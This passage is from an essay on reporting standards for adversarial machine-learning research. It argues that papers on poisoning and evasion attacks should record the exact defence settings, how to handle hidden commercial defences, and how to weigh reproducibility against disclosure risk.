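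The record also specifies that the two results with poison use the same emails. An attacker facing no filter could have placed the points much farther away and probably caused more than 19% error. A study could report that result too, but it would instead measure how much damage the filter prevents when the attacker knows whether the filter is there.

### Are released code and a citation enough?

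A paper can reasonably leave details to its code and citations if it provides a permanent copy of the code and the command behind each result, since a reader can work out most of the other details from those. Code specifies exactly what prose often leaves vague, and a citation can lead readers to the full formula. Writing everything out in the paper takes time and creates another opportunity for the paper and code to disagree.

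A reader still needs a description to tell whether the code does what the authors intended. When people objected that releasing code would spread its mistakes, Pineau and colleagues defended releasing it but agreed that writing a new implementation from the paper had significant value. The notes to the 2020 checklist describe the paper and the code as "two separate research artefacts", each with its own checklist.

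A citation may also fail to identify the defence, because the cited work can contain several. The work cited by the fairness-poisoning paper, for example, has five filters. Authors can reduce the risk of a mismatch between the paper and the code by having the program save the filter's name, its threshold, the number of clean and poisoned points removed, and the Git commit at the end of each run. Copying those values into an appendix takes little work, and they describe what the program ran, including any defaults the authors forgot.

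### Page limits and reviewers' time

A paper that tests three attacks against five filters on four datasets has 60 combinations to report. NeurIPS allows nine pages of content, and USENIX allows 13 for the body of a submission. Appendices help only partly, because accepted USENIX papers can't exceed 20 pages in total and reviewers don't have to read optional appendices.

Most of the entries would be the same across the 60 experiments, however. Authors could describe each filter once and use a table for the values that change. NeurIPS sets no page limit for technical appendices, and a longer table could go in the repository that USENIX already requires authors to preserve. The paper itself needs enough detail for readers to understand the claim. For the invented spam experiment, one sentence would do most of the work:

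"Before training, the defender removed the 5% of emails in each class farthest from the class average, computed from clean and poisoned data together; the attacker knew this rule."

That takes 29 words and covers the score function, removal fraction, fitting data, treatment of clean emails and attacker's knowledge.

Better evidence supports the objection that reviewers won't use another form. In the NeurIPS 2019 survey, only 34% of reviewers who answered found the reproducibility checklist useful for evaluating a submission. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, but looked at it in only 2,255 (43%). Pineau and colleagues didn't know how accurately authors had completed the checklist, or whether it had improved the papers.

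The format may be partly responsible. In 2019, the answer was "yes" for 97% of submissions when the question was whether the mathematical setting, algorithm or model was clearly described. Someone who had written "anomaly detector B" in an algorithm could also answer "yes" in good faith. An empty field labelled "removal fraction" would be harder to overlook, and a reviewer could spot it without reading any code.

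Some evidence from medicine supports reporting checklists. Pineau and colleagues cite a study that found the CONSORT checklist for randomised trials made reports more complete on 22 items. Nobody appears to have tested a similar record for attack papers, and one might work less well. Conferences could try it first on papers that claim an attack succeeds against a defence, since other authors would have nothing to enter.

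Artifact evaluators can check the entries more easily than paper reviewers can, because they already have the program running. They could compare the record with the launch command and the saved output. At IEEE S&P, at least two evaluators examine each artifact, but authors don't have to submit one, so this check would miss some papers. Readers of those papers would still have the record.

### Defences that the attacker cannot see

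Researchers who attack a commercial service often don't know whether it filters inputs, changes them or uses a specially trained model. A rule that required a complete record could prevent them from publishing attacks on widely used systems. It would also lead them to rely more on laboratory tests, which Arp and colleagues criticise when authors don't discuss the tests' practical limits. Of the authors who answered that team's survey, 92% agreed that security papers often rely on laboratory tests alone.

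The record should therefore accept "unknown" as an entry. NeurIPS already makes room for closed models, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". For a hidden defence, authors can still report four things:

- The dates of the test. If they send the same 100 inputs at the start and end, and the service blocks 5 the first time and 40 the second, it has probably changed in between.
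- The version, or at least the product and model names that the provider displayed, along with any settings the researchers chose.
- The observed behaviour, including how often the service returned an error, refused to answer or gave a normal response.
- Results for the same attack against an open reference defence, with a complete record.

Suppose researchers send 200 altered images to a service, which misclassifies 120, returns errors for 50 and classifies 30 correctly. The errors could come from a filter that recognises adversarial examples or from an unusual file format. Sending the original images in the same format would help to separate these explanations. Even then, the researchers should claim only that the attack worked on 120 of 200 images on the stated dates, not that it beat a particular kind of filter.

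Other researchers can check the reference defence, but it doesn't identify the hidden one. ACM similarly lets authors leave out proprietary components but asks for substitutes for proprietary data. Pineau and colleagues suggest adding results on an open dataset when the original data are confidential.

Conferences differ on whether they will evaluate private artifacts. For its 2026 symposium, USENIX let authors apply for the functional and reproduced badges even if they couldn't make their files public. IEEE S&P won't evaluate proprietary artifacts that authors never intend to release.

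For tests on a live service, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) asks researchers to consider the provider's computing and staff costs, possible damage to the system and effects on other users. A study may therefore have to limit its test inputs, and should then report how many it used and the resulting uncertainty.

### Harm from publishing details

Publishing a working attack together with the exact threshold of the filter it evades could help criminals before anyone has fixed the problem. USENIX's 2026 rules let authors withhold artifacts "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed", and its 2027 call also mentions adversarial risk.

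The risk is much smaller when an experiment uses a published defence on a public dataset. Anyone can already read how the L2 filter works, and the removal fraction used in a laboratory experiment doesn't reveal the settings of a company's spam filter. If the attack code is dangerous, the authors can withhold it and still describe the defence. Describing the defence also fits the usual security assumption that attackers know how it works.

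For a defence in use, delaying release will often be enough. In its 2026 rules, USENIX expects researchers to tell the responsible company about a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait. IEEE S&P can support delayed release of artifacts, and USENIX recommends restricted storage for sensitive files, which keeps a permanent copy without making it public. The authors could deposit the full record in restricted storage and publish a version without the threshold.

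Some operators may never fix the problem, and the details could remain dangerous for years. In that case, the authors may be right to withhold them indefinitely, but they can still state which items are missing and why, and report how the attack performed against an open defence. Readers could then tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one and avoid searching the released code for a setting that was never there.
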